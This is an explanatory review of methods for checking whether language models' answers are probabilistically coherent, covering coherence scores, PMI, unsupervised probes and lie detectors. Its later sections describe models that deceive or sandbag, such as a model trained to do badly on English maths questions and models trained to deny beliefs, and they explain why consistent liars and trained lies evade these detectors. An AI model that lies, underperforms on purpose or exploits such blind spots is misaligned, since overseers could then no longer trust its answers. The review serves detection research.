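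Matta and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules in place. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its violations of the conjunction rule by 41%, but its confidence remained almost as sensitive to rewording as before. Training a larger Llama model on human preferences improved calibration slightly but increased conjunction violations by 15%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that methods with good calibration often fail when the prompt changes, so there is evidence beyond CoherenceBench that good calibration doesn't ensure consistency.

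In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues train a model to be coherent using Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises the model when a Dutch book could exploit its stated probabilities on four kinds of related questions. This improved coherence more than training on Brier scores did, including on questions unlike those used in training. The comparison doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate, because it measured only coherence, which the method rewards. Andrews and Sarkar similarly suggest using their guaranteed profit as a training signal, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books.

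### Looking for coherent beliefs inside the model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied the rule for complements to a model's internal activations instead of its stated answers. They wanted to find out what a model treats as true even when its output is false. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true.

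The probe never sees the correct answers. Training adjusts it to minimise

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is Hess and Levine's squared measure, which they scaled to match it. On its own it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards decisiveness. The loss is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 for 1 and 0. The incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.04 + 0.25, or 0.29.

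The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one option. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues added questions with wrong answers to the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed above 80%. The loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true", so they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

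*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that a probe can minimise the loss without detecting knowledge. The probe can use any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the text mentions a banana. If it gives the two possible answers probabilities of 1 and 0 for every question in the first group, and 0 and 1 for every question in the second, its loss is exactly zero, whatever the correct answers are.

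They then tested whether this happens in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many of the trained probes detected the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Standard clustering methods, which don't use the consistency rule, performed about as well as the probe on unmodified prompts. The original method therefore probably worked more because of how Burns and colleagues paired the texts than because of the consistency rule. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise warns that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge.

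Hess and Levine propose training probes on many related events, so that the probes must also obey the rules for conjunctions and unions. This would often exclude the banana feature, since a random word need not follow those rules. The opinions of a character who is wrong but consistent could still satisfy every rule of probability, so this training would not exclude them.

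## How does a prior over behaviours turn a set of answers into a score?

Qiu and colleagues propose a coherence score that measures how probable the answers are together under a prior, usually a trained language model. Rules of logic and probability test only the relations that somebody has written down, but this score doesn't require anyone to list those relations. They designed it so that a program could search for high-scoring answer sets, but it can also serve as a warning, because a very low score means the answers rarely occur together under the prior.

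### From contexts to a score

An answer set contains one behaviour from each context. Two contexts with three behaviours each therefore allow nine answer sets, and twenty contexts with four behaviours each allow about 1.1 trillion. An answer set can't contain two different replies to the same question, so scoring repeated replies requires treating each repetition as a separate context.

The coherence score, χ, takes the answers one at a time. It adds the log-probability of the first answer, the log-probability of the second given the first, and so on:

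χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

No probability exceeds 1, so no term is above 0, and adding an answer can never raise the score. A set of fifty answers will usually score lower than a set of five, so raw scores are best compared between sets of answers to the same questions.

The order of the answers makes no difference if the probabilities obey the chain rule:

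P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁) = P(a₂) × P(a₁ given a₂)

Both sides equal the joint probability of the two answers. The rule also applies when earlier answers are fixed, so swapping any two adjacent answers in a longer list leaves the score unchanged. Repeated swaps can produce any order, so every order gives the same score, the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers.

### Burgers and fries

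The example of sauces for burgers and fries shows how the score works. Qiu and colleagues' full table contains a small number, ε, for combinations that hardly anyone chooses. With ε = 0.001, the joint probabilities are:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.302 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
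| Fries: other | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Total | 0.302 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 1 |

The totals are the marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each sauce for one food, ignoring the other food. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives mustard on burgers a marginal of 0.3, the same as mayonnaise. With ε = 0 the mustard column adds up to 0.35, which is the figure used in the paper's appendix. The difference matters because the example depends on mayonnaise being the least popular choice for each food separately, even though mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair.

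| Burger and fries | First answer | Second given first | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | −1.73 | −0.01 | −1.74 |
| Mustard, ketchup | −1.52 | −1.00 | −2.52 |
| Mayonnaise, ketchup | −1.73 | −8.24 | −9.97 |

In the first row, a burger with mayonnaise has a probability of 0.302, or −1.73 as a logarithm. Someone who chooses it almost always dips their fries in mayonnaise too (0.300 / 0.302, or 0.993), so the second answer adds almost nothing to the total. In the third row, starting with the fries instead gives −1.52 and −8.45, which still total −9.97.

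The third pair is 174 times less probable than mustard with ketchup, but it isn't a contradiction, because someone can sincerely put mayonnaise on a burger and dip their fries in ketchup. It scores badly only because it doesn't fit the habits the prior describes. Setting ε to 0 would turn the prior's constraint into a strict logical rule and give the forbidden pairs a score of minus infinity. A language model rarely assigns a probability of exactly 0, so under a real prior an impossible combination and an unusual taste can get similar scores.

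### Counting the bits

The negated score is also the number of bits needed to write down the answer set, if the writer and the reader both have the prior and use the shortest codes for the most probable sets. This number is called the description length, and it is small for a set that follows a pattern. Rounded up to whole bits, the three sauce pairs need codes of 2, 3 and 10 bits.

Suppose that, under the prior, whoever answers twenty yes-or-no questions has a fixed tendency to say yes, and every strength of tendency is equally likely. The first "yes" then has a probability of 1/2, a second "yes" after it has 2/3, a third has 3/4, and so on. Twenty in a row have a probability of 1/21 and score about 4.4 bits, compared with 20 bits if each answer were an independent coin toss. Most of the 4.4 bits come from the first few answers, because each "yes" makes the next one more probable. Ten yeses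 and ten noes score 21.9 bits in any order.

But a set of answers that takes few bits to encode can still be full of contradictions. If ten of the twenty questions are the negations of the other ten, answering yes to all twenty produces ten contradictions, yet a consistent set takes 17.5 more bits to encode. The problem is the prior, which doesn't depend on what the questions mean.

A milder form of this problem can occur with real language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related score in internal coherence maximization, a method for labelling data automatically. On Alpaca, a collection of user requests with pairs of replies to compare, the search almost always gave every item the same label unless the researchers also applied a hand-written rule. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

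Qiu and colleagues argue that language models often answer in whichever voice is most common for a topic in their training data. Each reply can then be probable by itself while the set mixes incompatible views, which takes more bits to describe than a single view. The argument is plausible when a model switches views haphazardly, but weaker when the switching follows a simple rule. A model that agrees with every user contradicts itself constantly, as in the replies about MSG, but agreeing with the user is itself a pattern. After a few such replies, a prior may assign a high probability to more of the same.

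### Three ways to supply the prior

The chain rule holds exactly in a Bayesian model, which includes a hidden quantity, such as the tendency to say yes, and updates its estimate of that quantity after each answer. Scoring takes little computation if the model has a simple formula. Without one, a full probability table for 20 questions with four options each would need over a trillion entries, and nobody can write down a realistic table for everything people ask a chat assistant.

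A language model can supply the probabilities if the prompt contains the earlier questions and answers. The model calculates a probability for every token it reads, so one pass over the list of questions and answers provides all the terms of χ. The list has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In Wen and colleagues' tests, about 160 Alpaca examples fitted, but a single example from a commercial assistant's training data can be thousands of tokens long.

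The remaining option is finetuning, which means training the model further. A developer trains the model on the first answer, records the probability it now assigns to the second, trains on that answer too, and continues through the list. The negated score is the sum of each answer's loss when it arrives, where loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This removes the limit on length but requires a training step after every answer.

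The prior can be a different model from the one being examined. Qiu and colleagues suggest a pretrained model for judging truthfulness, a model of what people find easy to understand for judging clarity, and a safety-trained model for detecting misaligned behaviour. Each would give the same answers a different score, so a score means little without knowing which prior was used.

### Does the order matter in practice?

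A left-to-right language model obeys the chain rule on any single text, because it computes the text's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that in theory this probability doesn't depend on the order in which one breaks the text down. It attributes several reported exceptions to experimental errors, such as leaving out the token that marks the start of a text. But a prompt that asks about the burger first is a different text from one that asks about the fries first, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that they get the same score.

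Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, tested the chain rule on pairs of neighbouring words. They hid both words and calculated their joint probability twice, filling in the words once in each order. All 18 models showed a systematic difference between the two results on Wikipedia text, and 16 did on news articles. The models are old, and the Llama 2 models among them had to fill gaps by following an instruction instead of continuing a text, which may have increased the discrepancies. However, the test detects only a consistent bias in one direction, so the two models that passed on news articles may still have violated the rule on individual pairs.

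The length of the list may matter too. Suppose an exact Bayesian model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and one more answer, drawn from the model's own predictions, is added to the list. The new probability may be higher or lower, but it must still average 0.6. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that language models met this condition over short sequences but deviated from it over longer ones.

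The order of examples in a prompt also affects accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the same solved examples into a prompt in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points, almost as much as when they replaced the examples (2.25 points). For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

For χ, the most useful measure of order dependence is the number of bits it adds. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proves that averaging a model's predictions over several orders takes fewer bits, on average, than using one order picked at random, unless the order makes no difference. On MMLU, averaging over 16 orders saved only about 0.003 bits per question for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When models had to answer from separate pieces of evidence,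 averaging saved about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

An order effect of 0.15 bits per token would add up to 3 bits over twenty tokens. That is more than the 0.8-bit gap between the two ordinary sauce pairs, but less than the gap of at least 7.4 bits between either of them and the clashing pair. Order effects of this size would make small differences in χ meaningless but would not hide a large one.

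The sensitivity to order comes from the position information that most language models attach to each token. When Chlon and colleagues trained small models without it, the predictions were identical in every order, apart from rounding error. But removing this information from an existing model is risky. Resetting the positions inside each example made Qwen2.5-7B much less sensitive to order in a task where order carried no information, but badly damaged its performance in a task where only the first example was relevant.

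Finetuning may be able to teach a model when the order of answers matters. The models in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) learned from records of human choices. In one task, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer depended on the person's previous answer, and the models remained sensitive to order, as they should. Answers from independent conversations are like the first task, since no conversation influences the next.

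Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how large the error can be for prompts or for finetuning, where the order of the training data also matters. They expect it to be modest when the questions are well mixed, and note that their search method needs only the probability of each answer given others, not an exact joint probability. This point is less reassuring for the use of χ as a warning, which depends on the value of χ itself. It is sensible to score the same answers in several random orders and disregard differences in score smaller than the spread across orders.

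### Different words for the same answer

The score depends on probabilities, not on whether two strings match. If "yes" and "yeah" make the later answers equally probable, they have the same effect on the later terms of χ. Qiu and colleagues therefore rely on the prior to treat equivalent wordings alike.

This doesn't remove the penalty for the wording itself. If the prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "yeah" 0.2, the penalty for "yeah" is 1.6 bits larger, although the meaning is the same. Long replies are also penalised, because each additional token usually lowers the reply's probability. One attempted correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which subtracts the log-probabilities of the separate answers from their joint log-probability.

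A simpler remedy is to allow only a few fixed answers, such as "True" and "False", as Wen and colleagues do. Some of the probability will still fall on other replies. If a model gives "True" 0.3 and "False" 0.1, rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, but the missing 0.6 suggests that the model would normally have replied differently. Chlon and colleagues therefore report the missing share alongside the rescaled probabilities. In their tests on sequences of digits, 9 to 16% of the probability fell outside the permitted answers after four examples, and about 0.1% or less after 256. With free text, one would have to add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning, and there are too many to list.

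### How mutual predictability differs

Wen and colleagues' score, mutual predictability, asks how probable each answer is given all the others, not only the earlier ones. For two answers it is

log₂ P(a₁ given a₂) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁)

The two scores rank the sauce pairs in the same order but space them differently:

| Burger and fries | χ | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | −1.74 | −0.02 |
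| Mustard, ketchup | −2.52 | −2.01 |
| Mayonnaise, ketchup | −9.97 | −16.69 |

Answering mayonnaise to both questions scores almost 0 for mutual predictability, because each answer makes the other nearly certain. The score doesn't depend on how common mayonnaise is. The clashing pair scores worse than under χ because the clash counts twice, once in each direction.

Mutual predictability can score a rare view as highly as a common one. For example, a prior might have 99% of people holding one pair of opinions, 1% holding the opposite pair, and nobody mixing them. Each opinion then perfectly predicts its partner, so both pairs have a mutual predictability of 0. Their coherence scores differ, at −0.01 for the common pair and −6.64 for the rare one. Philosophers have a related dispute about reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree.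 Some worry that justification becomes circular if beliefs may support each other in both directions.

Mutual predictability isn't a description length either, because a reader would need the second answer to decode the first and the first to decode the second. Qiu and colleagues expect χ and mutual predictability to favour similar answer sets when there are many questions and each answer reveals only a little about the rest, because the earlier answers then provide nearly all the useful information. In the example with twenty questions, ten yeses and ten noes score −21.9 for χ and −21.4 for mutual predictability. Twenty yeses score −4.4 and −1.4, mainly because χ scores the first few answers before the pattern is established.

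Conditioning on all the other answers also takes more computation. Prompting requires a separate calculation for each answer instead of one pass over the list, and finetuning would require a separate model for each answer, trained on all the others. Wen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data into groups and training one model for each group on everything outside it. With 5,000 labels and ten groups, they train ten models per round instead of 5,000. Qiu and colleagues mention two other shortcuts. One is to train a single model on everything and then remove the influence of one answer, and the other is to merge models trained on different parts of the list.

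### Links that nobody wrote down

Hand-written rules leave many questions unconnected. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without writing correct code. Their rule requires opposite labels within the first pair and within the second, which leaves four ways to label the statements. One of these labels both honesty and hacking the tests as harmless. No rule connects the two pairs, but a language model has learned that honesty and writing correct code both count as harmless, so this labelling gets a lower score than the one that labels honesty and writing correct code as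 harmless.

Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability probably enforces many such probabilistic links, which general logical rules can't easily express. In an experiment that supports this, removing the hand-written rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, so most of the useful constraint there came from the model, though the rule remained essential on Alpaca.

The same background knowledge could help detect the contradiction between the replies about MSG, for which a solver has no reliable rule. The prior only has to make "totally safe" less probable once the prompt contains the advice not to eat too much. Qiu and colleagues extend the idea to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on some tasks. Each poor answer may look like an ordinary mistake on its own but may be improbable given the model's good answers to similar questions.

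A prior can only contribute links that the model has learned. To test this limit, Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the poem that mentioned the sun was always labelled the better one. This rule was simple but unrelated to what the model had learned about good poetry, and their method did no better than guessing.

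## Can that score tell a contradiction from an unusual answer?

The raw coherence score χ cannot tell a contradiction from an unusual answer, because it falls when answers are rare or numerous as well as when they conflict. Suppose one person in a thousand is allergic to lupin flour, and exactly those people avoid it. Under a prior that reflects this, "I'm allergic to lupin" and "I avoid lupin flour" each have a probability of 0.001, as does the pair. The pair therefore scores −9.97 bits, the same as mayonnaise on the burger with ketchup for the fries, even though the allergy answers imply each other and the sauce answers conflict.

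Enough ordinary answers together reach the same score. Sixty-six unrelated answers with a probability of 0.9 each would score about −10 bits, although none of them is surprising.

### Subtracting the score of each answer alone

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the joint probability of the answers with the probability they would have if they were independent. For two answers it is

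PMI = log₂ P(a₁ and a₂) − log₂ P(a₁) − log₂ P(a₂)

The first term is χ. If the two answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, so the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if the answers occur together more often than independent answers would, and negative if they do so less often.

If the allergy answers were independent, they would occur together once in a million cases. They actually do so once in a thousand, so their PMI is log₂ 1,000, or +9.97. The clashing sauces would have a joint probability of 0.302 × 0.349, or about 0.105, if they were independent. Their actual joint probability is 105 times smaller, which gives a PMI of −6.72. The PMI of every sauce pair is:

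| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | +1.72 | −6.72 | −6.72 |
| Fries: ketchup | −6.72 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| Fries: other | −6.72 | +0.51 | +0.51 |

Only the four clashing pairs have negative scores, so PMI separates unusual answers from unusual combinations. However, an unusual combination, such as the clashing sauces, is not necessarily a contradiction.

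The chain rule gives another way to write the same quantity:

PMI = log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) − log₂ P(a₂)

In this form, PMI measures how much the first answer changes the probability of the second. Learning that someone puts mayonnaise on burgers lowers the probability of ketchup on their fries from 0.349 to 0.0033.

For a longer set, PMI is χ minus the sum of the separate answers' log-probabilities. It can detect a conflict that involves more than two answers, such as the one about Ann, Ben and Cara. If all six orders of their ages are equally likely, any two of the model's three answers have a PMI of only −0.58. All three have a joint probability of 0, so their PMI is minus infinity. Given the first two answers, a real language model would still assign the third a small probability, but a good one would make it much lower than the third answer's separate probability.

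A total for the whole set can also hide a conflict. If nine answers support each other and add 1 bit each, and a tenth conflicts with them and subtracts 6 bits, the PMI is +3 bits. Finding the conflict requires a score for each answer.

### A detector for individual answers

Qiu and colleagues use PMI to score whole sets of answers and give no procedure for finding which answer conflicts with the others. The design suggested below builds on their score and is untested.

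It begins by changing the comparison. Ordinary PMI compares the second answer's probability after the first question and answer with its probability when nothing comes before it. But the first question can change the probability by itself. A prior that has just read "Is MSG harmful?" may expect a discussion of risks, and so make "totally safe" less probable before anyone has answered. A better measure keeps the first question in both prompts:

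shift = log₂ P(a₂ given q₁, a₁ and q₂) − log₂ P(a₂ given q₁ and q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the questions. A prompt that leaves the first question unanswered is unusual text, which may distort the second term. If the first question has only a few possible answers, one can instead calculate the probability of a₂ after each of them and average the results, weighting each by the probability of that first answer. In an exact Bayesian model, this average equals the probability the second term should measure.

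The detector then compares the answer with its rivals in the same context. A formal first reply might make every casual reply to the second question less probable, whatever it says. A contradiction should lower the probability of one answer relative to the others. The following probabilities for replies to "Is MSG safe?" are invented:

| Reply | After the first question alone | After advice not to eat too much | Shift (bits) |
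|---|---|---|---|
| "It is totally safe" | 0.30 | 0.06 | −2.32 |
| "It is safe in normal amounts" | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.81 |

The first reply has lost 3.13 bits relative to the second, so it is worth checking. If both replies had become five times less probable, the difference would be 0 and the detector would flag neither.

To set a threshold for warnings, a developer can collect answer sets that people or a solver have found consistent, record the lowest relative shift in each, and choose the threshold so that only 1% of these sets fall below it. The developer uses the lowest shift in each set because every answer is another chance of a false alarm. If each of twenty answers had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of consistent sets would trigger a warning.

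The threshold may not suit new questions, and small mistakes in setting it can greatly change the results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that set an earlier lie detector's threshold. The original researchers had reported that the detector caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the correction, it caught 73.2%.

Even if the false-positive rate really is 1%, many of the detector's warnings can be false when contradictions are rare. Suppose 20 sets in 1,000 contain a contradiction and the detector catches 14 of them. It will also flag about 10 of the 980 consistent sets, so 10 of its 24 warnings will be false. If the false-positive rate rises to 5% on new questions, the detector will give 49 false warnings and the same 14 correct ones.

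The last step is to locate the conflict by removing one answer at a time and scoring the rest. By the chain rule, each answer contributes the following amount to the set's PMI, and removing the answer subtracts it:

log₂ P(answer given all the others) − log₂ P(answer)

Mutual predictability adds up the first term, and the second term corrects it for how rare the answer is. The amount is negative for an answer that conflicts with the rest, so removing that answer raises the PMI. The more negative the amount, the worse the answer fits. Computing the amount for each of twenty answers takes about twenty more passes through the prior.

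Removing answers can show which ones are involved in a conflict, but not which of them is wrong. If only two answers clash, removing either one improves the score equally. If three replies call MSG safe and one calls it poisonous, removing the last improves the score most. The method would single out that reply even if it were the only true one.

### Why the detector would raise false alarms

A true answer that is only surprising by itself isn't flagged, because its low probability appears in both terms and cancels out. But two true answers can be flagged as a contradiction if the prior makes them unlikely together. For example, if the prior reflects that most mammals bear live young but contains little information about platypuses, "the platypus lays eggs" will lower the probability of "the platypus is a mammal". A prior with more information would avoid this mistake, but would make similar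 ones about recent discoveries.

A model may also have a good reason to change its answer. It might advise a patient to rest on Monday and to go to hospital on Tuesday, after the fever has risen. The prior can account for the change only if the prompt includes the new temperature, so a detector that shortens each question will raise more false alarms. Ambiguity and indifference, which Graham and colleagues identified as harmless causes of varying answers, can also lead to false alarms. If a model continues 1, 2, 4 with 8 in one conversation and with 7 in another, a prior that favours one interpretation throughout may assign that pair of answers a low probability.

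Changes of style are harder to exclude, because a uniform style raises the coherence score. Qiu and colleagues saw this effect when they tested whether a search for coherent answers would settle on a single persona. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer twelve science questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from somebody who had lost their job, and repeatedly rewrite each answer with the others in view. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones. One answer called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

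Qiu and colleagues describe this example as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, a plain textbook explanation placed among such answers could get a low score without contradicting any of them. Comparing it with alternative explanations in the same plain style should remove most of the penalty.

### What it would miss

The detector can find only the contradictions that the prior can identify. A small model may be able to detect that "safe" and "poisonous" conflict, but not that two pages of algebra rest on incompatible assumptions. A larger prior should detect more of these conflicts, but it needs more compute.

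Copied phrasing can hide a contradiction even when the prior makes that contradiction less probable. Language models tend to make words more probable if they have already appeared in the prompt. Suppose the second reply repeats ten words from the first, each of which becomes twice as probable, while the one word that reverses the meaning becomes 64 times less probable. Repetition adds 10 bits and the contradiction subtracts 6, so the reply's shift is +4. Comparing the reply with a rival that differs only in the crucial word solves this, because both gain the same 10 bits and the difference between their shifts depends only on the contradiction.

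Writing such rivals is easy for yes-or-no questions. For free-text advice, a person or a model has to rewrite each reply to agree with the earlier one while changing nothing else. This brings back some of the work that the coherence score was supposed to avoid, although the score still doesn't require a list of logical rules.

False answers that agree with each other also pass, because each one makes the next more probable.

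### The experiment on mathematics solutions

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Qiu and colleagues on HARDMath, a collection of difficult applied mathematics problems. They formed sets of about five problems on closely related topics. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to some sets and, as instructed, "incorrect but convincing" solutions to others. The prior was Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model far too weak to check the mathematics.

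They scored each set of solutions in two ways. The first score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the small model assigns to each solution separately, and the misleading solutions did better on it. The second, PMI, subtracts that sum from the coherence score of the whole set, and the honest solutions did better on it. The small model was therefore more informative when it processed the solutions together.

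Qiu and colleagues call the first score "LLM-as-a-Judge", but they used the small model only to supply probabilities, not to judge whether a solution was correct. The sum of log-probabilities measures how predictable a text is, so it's unsurprising that fluent, convincing errors scored well. The experiment doesn't compare PMI with a model prompted to evaluate the solutions and give reasons, which is the method a developer would normally consider.

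It is also hard to measure the score's reliability from this result, because Qiu and colleagues report no error rate or threshold and don't say in their description how many sets they scored. They plot both scores against solution length, which matters because a longer solution has a lower total log-probability and more room for the shared notation that raises PMI. They don't report how well PMI separates honest from misleading solutions of equal length.

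Shared methods may also explain part of the difference. Correct solutions to related problems often follow the same steps, so each one makes the next more predictable, while invented errors can differ from problem to problem. PMI would be higher for the honest sets because their solutions share a method, even if none of the misleading solutions contradicted each other. That would still be useful for finding bad mathematics, but it would be weak evidence that PMI can find contradictions.

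Detectors can easily learn such side effects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes designed to detect lies from a model's internal activations. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes rated the truthfulness of "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed instructions as more truthful. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies lying in their training examples.

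Each set of solutions in the HARDMath experiment was either all honest or all misleading, so the experiment doesn't show whether PMI can find one bad answer among several good ones. It also includes no pairs of answers that people had labelled as contradictory. Researchers could run a more informative test with Gu and Chen's families of logical questions, whose correct answers are known. They would replace one correct answer in each family with a contradictory one of the same length, then count how often the detector finds it and how often it flags an unaltered family.

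### Must a deceptive model give improbable answers?

Qiu and colleagues argue that the HARDMath result reflects a general property of deception. A deceptive solution has to avoid the true statements that would expose it, so it can look plausible on its own but improbable alongside related solutions. They even argue that making answers jointly plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to telling the truth. They make the same argument about sandbagging.

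This works best for an occasional liar, whose false answers can be compared with true ones. A consistent liar provides no such contrast. Suppose that under the prior, 99% of speakers are honest and 1% are liars, and that honest speakers answer each question correctly, and liars falsely, with a probability of 0.95. The probability that the first answer is false is then about 0.06. If every earlier answer was false, the probability rises to 0.19 for the second answer, 0.76 for the third and 0.94 for the fourth, because each false answer makes it more likely that the speaker is a liar.

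| Four answers | χ | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| All true | −0.31 | +0.04 |
| All false | −6.94 | +9.39 |
| Two true, two false | −8.79 | −0.45 |

The mixed answers have the lowest score on both measures, as Qiu and colleagues' argument predicts. But the consistent liar, whose answers strongly predict each other, has the highest PMI. The coherence score ranks the honest speaker first, because liars are rare under this prior.

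PMI corrects for rarity, so it stops the detector from penalising people with unusual allergies, but it also removes the penalty for being a rare kind of speaker who always lies. Qiu and colleagues rely on that penalty when they answer the objection that a search for coherence might settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that facts in the pretraining data give most such theories a low coherence score from the start. That defence applies to χ but not to PMI.

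An experiment by von Klinski and colleagues shows how far a prompt can shift the probabilities. Their prompt contained a quiz that awarded points for false answers, and most of the sixteen answers already filled in were false. On the next question, the false answer was more probable than the true one in every test pair. The average log-likelihood was −0.001 for the false answers and −4.383 for the true ones. Because the prompt also included the scoring rule, earlier false answers alone may have a weaker effect. A separate collection paired honest answers with false ones from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. There, the honest answer was more probable in 83.1% of pairs.

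Fiction is another problem for the claim that joint plausibility amounts to truth. Pretraining data describe many invented worlds, and statements about such a world support each other even though they are false. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe did worst on characters from fictional worlds in all three models they tested. They suggest that the model may have trouble separating these worlds from reality because they are internally consistent and thoroughly described. If so, a language model used as a prior could also give a high coherence score to a fictional character's answers.

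Whether a joint score exposes sandbagging depends on which questions are in the set. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly on mathematics questions in English and to answer normally in other languages. On English questions alone, such a model would look consistently weak at mathematics. Adding the same problems in French would make the difference easy to see, but somebody would first have to suspect that language mattered.

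Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote the misleading solutions because it was prompted to, and that natural or trained deception may not produce the same signal. The argument therefore supports using the score to look for unexplained differences between answers, but not treating a high score as evidence of honesty.

### Catching lies with follow-up questions

Later questions can help expose a liar that stays consistent, but asking about the lie itself rarely works. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 repeated its lies in response to more than 80% of follow-up questions, without being told to. It never admitted lying when asked "Did you just lie?" A check for contradictions would have passed most of these conversations.

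They had more success with questions unrelated to the lie. After a suspicious answer, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each in a fresh copy of the conversation. Some were about lying, some were factual, and some were close to nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A simple classifier learned which patterns of replies tend to follow a lie. It uses the replies only as signs that the model is in the habit of lying, and doesn't check whether they contradict each other.

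The classifier separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly when the model had been told to lie. In role-play where lying served a goal, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed, its AUC was 0.76. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the factual questions, the AUC fell to 0.53, because a salesperson who lies about a dog has no reason to lie about geography. PMI would have the same problem, since true answers about geography neither support nor undermine a lie about a dog.

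Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that different experiments needed different thresholds, and that setting a threshold requires labelled examples. Their detector responds to a tendency to lie in later answers, so it can flag a model that has been told to lie but hasn't yet lied.

Cooney and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and found that it didn't extend to lies learned in training. They used 13 trained models whose written reasoning showed that they knew the truth they were denying. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, fell as follows:

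| Detector | Lies requested in the prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies. That figure is partly a result of how the researchers selected the examples, because they had kept only those where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

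A joint score might help with one of these models, which believed that every user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender. A single feminine translation is weak evidence of the belief, because French grammar often forces a choice of gender. Feminine forms in every translation would be much stronger evidence, and a score for the whole set could detect that pattern. But chat assistants routinely deny knowing a user's gender, so the prior might still assign the denial a high probability, even after those translations.

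*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) comes closer to a check for contradictions. It treats a correct answer to a simple question, followed by a wrong answer to a related complex one, as a sign of deception. If the model gets both wrong, the method counts this as bias or an honest mistake, so it misses a model that lies in both answers. It can also wrongly flag an honest model that finds the complex question too hard.

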